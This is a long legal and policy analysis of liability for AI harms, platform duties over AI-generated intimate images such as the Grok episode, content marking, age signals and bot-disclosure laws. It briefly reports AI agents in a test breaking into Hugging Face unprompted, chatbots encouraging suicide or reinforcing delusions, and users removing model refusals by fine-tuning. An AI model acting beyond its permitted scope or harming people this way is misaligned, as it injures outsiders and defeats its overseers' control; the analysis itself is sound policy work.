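Suppose a pharmacy chain offers customers a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A software firm built it by fine-tuning an open-weight model, and an inference provider runs it. The fine-tuning made the model less likely to refer doubtful cases to a pharmacist, and nobody noticed. The chatbot wrongly tells a customer that two drugs are safe together, and she spends a week in intensive care after taking them.

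| Defendant | Negligence | Product liability in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy (deployer) | Strong, if it let the chatbot give medical advice without checking it | Uncertain, because it may not count as a seller of the chatbot |
| Software firm (downstream developer) | Strong, if it did not test the model again after fine-tuning | Strong, if the court accepts that the chatbot is a product |
| Developer of the original model | Weaker; she must show that it should have given a warning or built sturdier safeguards | Weak, if the model was sound until the firm changed it |
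| Inference provider (host) | Weak, unless it knew about the problem | Weak, because it mainly sells a service |

If a legislature imposed strict liability on developers, the customer could sue the model's developer without having to prove it was careless. The developer would still argue that the fine-tuning caused her injury. In California, AB 316 would stop all four defendants from arguing that the chatbot acted autonomously, but they could still blame one another.

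Suppose a jury puts her loss at $400,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the software firm, 30% to the pharmacy and 20% to the developer. If the software firm has gone bankrupt, some states would let her collect the whole $400,000 from the pharmacy or the developer. In others, each defendant pays only its own share, so she would get $200,000.

Contracts can shift the cost again, because a developer that sells access to a model may require business customers to cover its losses from lawsuits. A small pharmacy could then end up paying a large developer's share. A model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI, would make developers of frontier models strictly liable and void such contracts. It would also ban forced arbitration and give victims six years to sue after discovering the injury. Victims could still bring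 existing negligence and product claims.

### Losses larger than the company

The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount that it can pay. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected loss is

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

If the developer has only $100 million, it faces an expected loss of

0.001 × $100 million = $100,000

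A precaution that costs $1 million and halves the risk would save society $5 million on average, but it would save the developer only $50,000. A developer that skips it is negligent under the *Carroll Towing* formula but comes out $950,000 ahead. Strict liability would not change this, because the developer runs out of money at the same point under either rule.

For the precaution to pay for itself, the developer would need enough assets, A, that

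0.0005 × A > $1 million

so A must exceed $2 billion. The largest developers pass this test easily. Anthropic's valuation of $1.3 trillion would cover a $10 billion judgment many times over. But much of a valuation like that consists of hopes for future sales, which a disaster could wipe out, and a pandemic could cost many trillions of dollars. Liability therefore works better for ordinary accidents than for the catastrophes that most frontier AI laws are about.

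Even a rich company will spend too little on precautions if victims seldom win compensation. A hacked business, for example, may never learn which model the attacker used. If only one case in five ends in full payment, the $1 million precaution saves a developer with unlimited assets just $1 million in expected payments, so the developer has no financial reason to take it.

### Insurance, punitive damages and fines

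A legislature could require developers to buy insurance. In the example, full cover would cost at least $10 million, the expected loss. If the insurer can verify that the developer has taken the precaution, the fair price falls to $5 million, so the developer saves $5 million on insurance by spending $1 million. Cover for only $1 billion would not give the developer enough reason to take the precaution, because the price would fall by only $500,000. If the insurer never inspects, insurance could leave the developer with less reason to be careful than before, since the developer would no longer be risking even its own $100 million.

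Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and they have no past AI catastrophes to learn from. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. The nuclear industry offers one solution. American reactor operators must buy about $500 million of insurance per site and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more, which brings the total coverage to roughly $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that amount, so victims of a worse accident would depend on Congress for further compensation.

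The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested another answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a small accident shows that a developer was running a much larger risk, he would let courts add punitive damages for the disaster that did not happen. Suppose that such small accidents are 100 times as likely as the $10 billion disaster, and that each does $2 million in damage. An extra award of $100 million would make the developer's expected payment

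0.1 × $100 million = $10 million

which matches the expected loss from the disaster, and the developer could just about afford it. This only works if the same precautions prevent both kinds of accident. The award would also be 50 times the actual damage, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times. Congress or a state would probably have to change the law first, and the constitutional limit might still get in the way.

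A company that breaks a rule that applies before harm occurs still has money to pay a fine. If a regulator has an even chance of catching a developer that skips the $1 million precaution, a $3 million fine would cost the developer $1.5 million on average. The maximum fine under SB 53, $1 million, would cost it $500,000 on average, so skipping the precaution would still save money. Such rules require a regulator to choose the precaution in advance, but the argument for tests and security rules before release is still strong for risks larger than any developer's assets. Lawsuits would then deal mainly with smaller losses.

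### The EU's new product rules

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so European claimants will not have to argue over whether a chatbot counts as one.

If the pharmacy's customer lived in Lyon, she would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the directive helps her with each step. A court can order the software firm to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the firm refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may have to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

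The software firm would be the chatbot's manufacturer. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market is liable as its manufacturer. A company that supplied a defective model as a component can also be liable. The inference provider might be liable too if the chatbot cannot work without its service. The pharmacy would normally face an ordinary negligence claim instead.

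Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. When a business builds such software into its own product, the business is liable, not the volunteer who wrote it. This protects hobbyists well, but it is less clear what happens when a large company gives away a model's weights and also makes money from running the model on its own servers. The company could argue that the free download is not commercial, while a claimant could argue that the whole arrangement is.

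A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defence. The defence could matter a lot for AI because developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and the poorer the available tests, the easier it is to argue that none would have found the fault.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Only people can claim, not companies, so Hugging Face could not have used it after the July attack. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool could not use it to recover her lost wages.

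In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled part of this gap by helping people bring negligence claims over AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

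The agents' attacks in 2026 revived the argument. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament, including Axel Voss, Kim van Sparrentak and Brando Benifei, saw gaps in the law. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has insisted that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The members of parliament have the better case on compensation, because the AI Act can lead to fines but not to payments for victims.

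### Suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

The most important early US ruling came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on the company's platform. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed.

The judge dealt with the mushroom-book problem by dividing the claims. Garcia could treat the app as a product in claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not in claims about ideas in the conversations. The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but the judge was not prepared to decide at that early stage that they were speech. Garcia could also pursue Google, partly as the alleged maker of a component, which suggests that a suit over an app can reach the app maker's suppliers.

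Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling still shows that such a claim can get past the first stage, which is often enough to make a company settle.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI for negligence and defective design in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got round its safeguards, and that he had broken its terms of use. These defences concern causation and misuse, which are likely to be the hardest points for many claimants. But a jury might conclude that a careful designer should expect a teenager to get round safeguards.

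In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions before he killed her and himself. Adams was not the user, so she had never accepted OpenAI's terms or had a chance to read its warnings. Claims like this test whether a developer owes a duty to third parties, which is also the main issue when an AI agent attacks another company.

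In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon found that the story was false. Walters could not prove that OpenAI had been careless or that the statement had damaged him. Someone fired because an employer believed a similar story would have a much better claim.

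### Whether Section 230 covers a model's answers

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually prevents Americans from suing a social network over what its users post. Under the 1996 law, an online service is not the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

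A chatbot's developer fits that definition rather well, because the model composes the answer to the user's question. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text generated by AI goes beyond selecting other people's content and so would not be protected. The law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said it does not cover generative AI.

The opposing argument is that a model rearranges what other people wrote in its training data, in response to a user's instructions. This is most persuasive when a chatbot repeats a web page almost word for word, and much less persuasive when it invents a crime that no source mentions. In the Garcia case, Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the suit under the First Amendment, not Section 230. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to explicitly exclude generative AI from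 Section 230's protection, but the Senate did not pass it.

The answer may also differ by layer. A repository has a fairly strong claim to protection against suits over model files, because other people create and upload them. An inference provider's claim is harder to judge, because it did not train the model but its machines generate each answer.

### Liability for what nobody intended

The July attack on Hugging Face pushed Congress towards making developers pay when their agents harm outsiders. Senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm.

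The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three main federal bills. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call its liability regime ambitious and say it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Such a rule fits the July attack closely, since nobody told the agents to break into Hugging Face. In a negligence suit, Hugging Face would have to find out how OpenAI ran its test and show that the precautions were inadequate, even though OpenAI knows far more about the test than any victim could. Basing liability on what the model did would spare the victim much of that work.

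The meaning of "unintended" is open to dispute. Suppose a business tells an agent to collect an unpaid bill, and the agent breaks into the debtor's bank account. Neither the business nor the developer intended that, so the developer would presumably pay. But if the business had told the agent to use any means necessary, the developer would argue that the customer intended the break-in. If a fraud ring asks a model for help with fraud and gets it, the model has done what its user intended, so victims would need a different claim.

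Fine-tuning raises the most serious objection to a rule of this kind. If "the developer's model" includes every later version, a company could have to pay for harm caused by versions that strangers altered and it has never seen. It could not price that risk, and might stop publishing weights. But if any alteration ends the developer's liability, a customer's trivial adjustment would leave the victim with nobody worth suing. A workable statute has to define how much alteration ends the developer's liability.

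There are several ways to draw that line. Under the EU's product directive, it depends on whether the modification is substantial. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would treat a deployer that substantially modifies a system as its developer. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on product liability (2026) similarly defines "substantial alteration" partly by whether someone other than the developer has materially changed what the model can do. All of these are better for this purpose than the European Commission's compute test, which doesn't cover someone who only removes a model's refusals.

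They share a weakness, though. Removing a model's refusals is clearly a substantial change, so liability might pass to whoever did it, often an anonymous person with no money. The substantial-change test works much better in the pharmacy case, because the software firm made the change, sold the result, and could have tested it.

### Safe harbours

Some legislators want to create safe harbours, which protect developers from certain claims if they meet set conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a bill from June 2025, would create one for cases where professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work for clients. The developer would have to publish a description of the model and its known failures, along with the main instructions that shape its behaviour, and keep both up to date. In return, clients could not sue the developer over the model's errors unless it had been reckless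 or dishonest.

Under the RISE Act, a patient whose doctor relied on an AI system's wrong diagnosis could still sue the doctor. This makes sense for an error that any competent doctor would notice. It makes less sense for a subtle fault that affects 10,000 doctors at once, because the developer could fix it once while each doctor would have to catch it separately. Most patients would still be compensated, since doctors carry insurance, but liability would fall on doctors, who are less able than the developer to prevent further injuries.

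*Untangling AI Openness*, a law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, describes a different problem that a safe harbour can address. A developer that publishes its safety tests, logs and instructions to the model creates evidence that claimants can use against it, so publishing nothing may be legally safer.

Nobel and colleagues therefore suggest safe harbours for the kinds of openness that help outsiders audit and improve a system. American evidence law has a similar rule. If a shop repairs a broken stair after a customer falls, the customer generally cannot use the repair to prove the shop was careless. A legislature could protect published safety tests in the same way and still let victims sue over the harm.

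Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, a developer could have had its model certified by a state-approved private body. It could then have used the certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage.

| Proposal | What the developer must do | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Publish and update documents about the model | Immunity when professionals use the model for clients, unless it was reckless or dishonest |
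| SB 813, as introduced | Pass a private body's certification | A defence against claims for injury and property damage |
| Harbour for transparency | Open its tests and records to outsiders | Less risk that openness will count against it |

SB 813 would have required more than paperwork, but its value would have depended on the certifiers. While tests remain poor, a certificate could deprive victims of a valid claim without making the model much safer. Of these ideas, protecting the documents harms victims least, because it does not take away their right to compensation.

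### Open weights, control and foreseeable misuse

American liability law may reward developers for giving up control of their models. The developer of a closed model can monitor and block its users, so a court can ask whether it did enough. A developer that has published the weights can argue that it had no control over the model when the harm occurred. Nobel and colleagues object that "the most irreversible form of openness" may therefore carry the least legal risk.

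People harmed by an AI system may be unable to recover compensation. Open-source licences almost always disclaim liability. Negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial losses, which rules out many claims by fraud victims. When many people have altered and passed on a model, a claimant may be unable to show whose conduct caused the injury.

A respectable argument for tying liability to control is that it seems unfair to make a company pay for a stranger's crime committed with a copy of its model that it can no longer withdraw. New York's highest court took a similar view of machinery in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The court held that the manufacturer did not have to design a gate that nobody could defeat.

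Courts in some other states ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the change. The law can also hold someone responsible for another person's crime if the risk of that crime is what made their own conduct careless, as when a landlord ignores a broken lock and a burglar walks in. By that standard, developers of open models would have difficulty arguing that they couldn't foresee the removal of safeguards, because people have already fine-tuned thousands of models to remove them.

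Foreseeability alone would make developers liable too often, because every developer can foresee some misuse of a useful model. A negligence court would also ask what precaution the developer should have taken. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data took one team less than 1% of its training compute, which would cost less than $1.4 million on a $140 million training run. If filtering halved a 1-in-1,000 chance of $10 billion in harm, it would prevent $5 million in expected harm, and leaving it out would be careless. The case would be much weaker for hacking, because nobody yet knows how well filtering works there.

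Causation would remain difficult to prove. If an attacker could have used any of three similar open models, each developer can argue that the attack would have happened without its model. The California Supreme Court faced a comparable problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where women could not identify which company had made a drug their mothers took. The court let them recover from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. That worked because the drugs were interchangeable, but AI models differ in ability, and nobody has reliable figures for how many copies are in use.

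The two positions are easier to reconcile if courts focus on the developer's decision to release the model. The developer had complete control at that point, and could have filtered the data, tested an altered version or kept the weights private. A court could judge the decision by what the developer knew at the time, without expecting the developer to police copies afterwards. Developers would then no longer escape liability by giving up control, and those that had taken sensible precautions would not have to pay for every later crime.

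Nobel and colleagues warn that broader liability could end volunteer projects, which cannot afford even a lawsuit they would win, and leave the field to large companies. They discuss shifting some responsibility to hosts that could foresee and prevent misuse, and to businesses that adopt a model without reading its published warnings. Holding the adopting business responsible suits the pharmacy case well, since the pharmacy had a choice of models and a duty to its customers. For models that could help cause mass casualties, neither approach replaces holding the developer responsible for its decision to publish. Few volunteers can afford to train such a model, so this liability would rarely fall on them.

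## What platforms must do about harmful AI-generated content

Someone whose face appears in a fake nude photograph usually wants it gone the same day, but a court may award damages only years later. If the person who posted the photograph refuses to delete it, only the platform can remove it.

### One image from generation to removal

Suppose a man copies a photograph of a colleague from her social media page. He uses a "nudification" website to turn it into a realistic nude and posts the result on a large social network. She finds it 12 hours later and reports it.

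| Step | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| He makes the image | No general federal ban if she is an adult | The website breaks the AI Act's ban | He commits a crime |
| He posts it | He commits a federal crime | Very large platforms must already have assessed and reduced the risk | He commits a crime; platforms must take proportionate steps to keep such images from users |
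| She reports it | The platform must offer a way to request removal | The platform must offer a way to report illegal content | The platform must make reporting easy |
| The platform responds | Removal within 48 hours | A timely decision, with no fixed deadline | Swift removal |

The EU's ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent applies to a website that offers such a tool, but probably not to someone who uses it privately, because the AI Act does not treat a person using AI for personal purposes as a deployer. National criminal law may still cover that person. In Britain, creating or requesting such an image has been a crime since 6 February 2026, according to the communications regulator, Ofcom (2026). In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes publishing such an image punishable by up to two years in prison, but does not punish making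 one. Minnesota has tried to ban the tools. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block that law. Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt, condemned the apps but called the law far too broad.

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, American platforms must remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request from the person depicted. They do not have to look for such images before they are reported. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* lists the four parts of a valid request: a signature, enough information to find the image, a good-faith statement that the person did not consent, and their contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies that it knows about.

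Platforms have had to follow these rules since May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces them and sent warning letters to a dozen websites in the first days. A victim cannot sue a platform under the act for missing the deadline, but she can report it to the FTC, as the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains.

Forty-eight hours is a long time on a social network. Suppose that half of a post's eventual views come in the first six hours, and half of the remainder in each six hours after that. The share of views that have already happened after t hours is

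1 − 2^(−t/6)

If a woman reports an image of herself 12 hours after it is posted and the platform takes the full 48 hours to remove it, the image has already had 99.9% of its views. If the platform removes it within two hours of her report, it has still had about 80%. On these figures, the deadline does little to limit the first wave of viewers. It is more useful against pictures that would otherwise stay online for years and appear in searches for her name.

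Copies are harder to deal with. A victim can use StopNCII.org to compute a hash of the image on her own device, and participating platforms can then block matching files without receiving the picture from her. Hashes designed for images also match many resized or slightly edited versions. But the man can generate a different fake in seconds, and it will not match the hash. Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

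### Assessing risks before anyone complains

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. They must also pay for independent audits. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

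This approach suits harms that platforms handle badly when they act on one report at a time, such as the fraud ring's advertisements. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) set out a case against Facebook and Instagram over scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures. The Commission preliminarily found that millions of these advertisements produced billions of impressions in the EU, and that the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest these findings. Among other measures, the Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers and exchange warnings with banks. Neither of these depends on which model the scammers used.

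The UK's Online Safety Act also requires risk assessments, but from small services as well as large ones. Platforms must take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering the most serious illegal content, and must minimise how long it stays up. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the Act covers posts made with AI in the same way as any other post.

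Collecting the fines has been difficult. Griffiths (2026) reported in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the services fined so far are small and based abroad. Large companies usually have British assets that bailiffs can seize, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the act will work against them.

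Ofcom can ask a court to block a site or cut off its payments and advertising, but only while the site is still breaking the law. A site can block British visitors when Ofcom investigates and let them back in later. Griffiths suggested that Parliament allow orders in advance, orders over unpaid fines alone, and orders that automatically cover copies of a banned site.

The EU has a similar problem with nudification websites. Nine of the ten most popular sites were still online on the day its ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Together the ten had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban, which carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. But it may be as hard to enforce against the companies that run these sites as against the ones that have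 not paid Ofcom. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. This may achieve more, because app stores and advertising networks bring the sites their customers.

### The Grok images of winter 2025–26

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok's account on X posted the results publicly. X and xAI belonged to the same corporate group, so one set of managers could change the model, the service around it and the social network.

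The most widely cited estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It put the number of sexualised images at about three million in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group did not look at every picture. It took a random sample of 20,000 from roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted, and used software to sort them, with people checking those that seemed to show children. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, and about 100 images were sexualised pictures of apparent children. Scaled up, this gives

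0.65 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

(100 / 20,000) × 4.6 million = 23,000

The sample contained only about 100 such images, so chance alone could move the second figure, 23,000, by about 20% either way, to between roughly 18,500 and 27,500. The group also counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so not all of the images were illegal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images, which is a stronger claim than the sample supports.

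A smaller study by the research group AI Forensics had similar findings. It examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The study used a Google model to estimate ages, and 2% of the images showed someone who seemed to be 18 or younger.

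Changes to Grok's service did the most to reduce the abuse. Around 9 January, X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers, and the New York Times found that the number of images fell sharply. Ofcom (2026) noted that by 15 January X had told regulators it had also stopped the account from making intimate images of people. Neither change required retraining the model. Deleting posts could not have worked as well, because Grok was making an estimated 190 sexualised images a minute.

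X said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where that is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), so the change did not cover places without such a law. Platform measures were also still needed for images already posted. X's reports to the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material led to some of the arrests of Grok users, according to Techdirt.

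Platform law probably helped bring about the change in the service. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on the 12th, three days before X announced the block. X also faced public anger and the threat of lawsuits, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The pressure could work this quickly because X's owner also controlled Grok. If the images had come from an unrelated website, Ofcom could have made X remove them but not change the generator.

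Britain's Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other, but generally not what a chatbot makes for one person. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app, although the same company and technology were involved.

By December 2026, neither of the main platform investigations had produced a decision. The Commission's case, opened on 26 January, was still pending on 3 December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the regulator narrowed its case to illegal content in October and had made no findings. Companies have also slowed Ofcom by contesting its requests for evidence. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the three companies lost a court challenge to demands for data on their content moderation.

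The episode also exposed a weakness in self-assessment. X had filed three annual risk reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to assess it. If the Commission agrees, it could require platforms to assess any model they build into their service before launch. This would be a form of testing for platforms that doesn't depend on a compute threshold.

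### Marks, provenance records and who reads them

Some laws try to help platforms and viewers recognise AI content. A machine-readable mark is a signal that software can detect, such as a faint pattern in an image's pixels. A provenance record is a signed note, attached to the file, that lists the tool used to make the file and any later edits. Taking a screenshot usually removes the record, but a pattern in the pixels is more likely to survive.

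| Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of generative AI systems, EU | Mark output in machine-readable form | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Deployers, EU | Disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers with over a million monthly users, California | Add hidden marks, offer visible labels and a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
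| Large platforms, California | Detect provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
| Sites that offer models for download, California | Not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the marks | 1 January 2027 |

The European duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act. Steptoe describes the extra four months for older systems. More than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office enforces the article for systems built into very large platforms, which would include Grok on X. California's dates come from a 2025 amendment to its AI Transparency Act.

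Marks on AI-generated content are useful only if somebody reads them. From January, California will require large platforms to do this. Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not, although the Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures a very large platform may need to take. A European platform could therefore receive a correctly marked image and show it without a label, unless it decides to add one after its own risk assessment.

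Open-weight models weaken the marking system further. Article 50 requires providers of open-source systems to include marking too, but separate software often adds the mark after the model has made the image, and anyone running a downloaded copy can delete that step. Users of the early Stable Diffusion image models could do so by removing a few lines of code. Developers can instead train a model to put the mark in everything it makes, but someone with the weights can remove that behavior by fine-tuning.

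A platform that finds no mark on an image cannot conclude that a camera took it. If platforms presented unmarked images as authentic, people who want to deceive others would gain from using models altered to leave out the mark. California's rule for model download sites may make such models harder to find, at least on sites that obey it.

A mark also does not show whether the person in the picture consented. The colleague's fake is just as harmful with a label, and platforms also need to remove a real photograph that a former partner posts without consent. Marks are more useful against a fake news photograph or an advertisement with a politician's cloned voice, where much of the harm depends on people believing it. Even then, they mainly help detect fakes by people who use mainstream services and do not bother to remove the marks.

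### Age signals and open-source systems

California's Digital Age Assurance Act shows how legislators can assign a duty to companies that are able to carry it out. The 2025 law requires the provider of an operating system, such as Apple's iOS or Microsoft's Windows, to ask for the user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account. The system then sends apps the user's age range. An image generator or a social network could use that signal to keep children away from sexual material without collecting identity documents itself.

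The law assumed that a company stood behind each operating system. But volunteers maintain many versions of the open-source system Linux, and some have no central accounts. According to Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, the original text also seemed to make people responsible for age signals if they had only contributed some code. After developers objected, legislators wrote a revision, AB 1856. It would apply the duty only to complete consumer products and exempt anyone who distributes a system under a licence that lets others copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

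Slater concludes that an actor's duties should depend on what it knows and controls. The exemption depends instead on the licence, which is only a rough guide to control. A large company could publish its operating system under an open licence, still run the user accounts, and have a good argument for skipping the age check. A test based on whether the distributor runs user accounts would fit the aim better. For now the gap is probably small, because few children set up Linux on their own.

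An age signal also works only if the app that receives it uses it correctly. Ofcom found that in some circumstances X had shown age-restricted pornography to users who had not proved they were adults. An age signal from the phone would not have prevented this fault, which X fixed after Ofcom raised it.

### Fast removal, mistakes and private messages

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms a strong reason to remove first and ask questions later. The FTC can seek just over $53,000 for each violation, and a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is not liable for the mistake. Suppose that leaving a picture up earns the platform $1. If the FTC punished every failure, removal would be the cheaper choice whenever the chance that a request is valid exceeds

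1 / 53,000 ≈ 0.002%

If the FTC punished one failure in a hundred, the figure would still be only about 0.2%. A platform following this reasoning would remove almost anything reported to it. The act gives the person who posted the picture no way to object and sets no specific penalty for false requests. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, which supports critics' fear that public figures will try to remove embarrassing but lawful pictures.

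The DSA protects better against mistaken removals. Platforms must tell users why they removed a post and let them appeal, and must temporarily stop processing reports from people who often send unfounded ones. Congress could add similar rules without extending the 48-hour removal deadline. The picture would stay down during the appeal, because removing a lawful picture for a few days usually does less damage than leaving an illegal one up for a few more.

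The case for short removal deadlines is much weaker for political content. A parody of a candidate loses most of its value if a platform takes it down and restores it only after the election, and people disagree far more about what is misleading than about whether a picture shows someone naked. LawAI reports that federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws could deter parody and satire. Legislators should reserve short deadlines for narrow categories such as intimate images.

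A service cannot search end-to-end encrypted messages for copies of an image, because only the sender and the recipient can read them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act exempts email but does not clearly exempt encrypted messaging, and it includes messages in its description of user content. A cautious company might therefore weaken its encryption, or check pictures on phones before users send them. Either would expose everyone's private conversations to errors and to governments that want to search for other things.

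Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom order a service to look for child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. The government said in 2023 that Ofcom would use the power only once technology made it feasible.

Leaving private messages alone also has a drawback, since people can pass a fake around a school or office without posting it in public. But any recipient can report it. Recipients already have a readable copy, so the service can verify the report and suspend the sender without searching anyone else's messages.

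## Detecting and labelling automated accounts

Deleting a harmful post does not stop the account from posting another. If software runs the account, its operator can open thousands more. The harm comes mainly from automated accounts, or bots, that pose as people. Many others, such as those that post earthquake warnings, are useful and openly automated.

A law can require operators to disclose their bots, platforms to look for them, or users to prove that they are human. Each approach binds a different party and fails in a different way, though people tend to call them all "bot laws".

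| Duty | Who has to act | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose a bot | Its operator or maker | California's SB 1001, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | Dishonest operators ignore it |
| Find bots | The platform | Risk assessments under the EU's DSA | Tests also flag real people |
| Prove you are human | Every user | Personhood credentials, so far mainly a proposal | Some people cannot get a credential, and others will sell theirs |

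### Making operators disclose their bots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), which took effect in July 2019, defines a bot as an online account where "all or substantially all" of the posts or actions are not the result of a person. Using a bot is illegal only if the operator means to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the message's content and to promote a sale or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

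Each condition leaves a gap. Scam workers who paste a model's messages into a chat by hand are probably not using a bot. A fake girlfriend who asks for a gift of money may not be promoting a sale, and a bot that stirs up hatred between elections may not be trying to influence a vote.

An early draft of the law would also have required platforms to let users report undisclosed bots, respond quickly, and send regular reports to the attorney general, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018). The final law expressly imposes no duty on platforms, although the platform is often the only party that can connect an account to its operator.

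Victims cannot sue under the law, but Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* pointed out that they might try the state's unfair competition law. No prominent enforcement case has followed in more than seven years. A bill to amend the law stalled in a Senate committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). State attorneys general have instead used older consumer protection, licensing and privacy laws to police AI products, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). This makes sense because a fraud case does not usually require proof that software ran the account.

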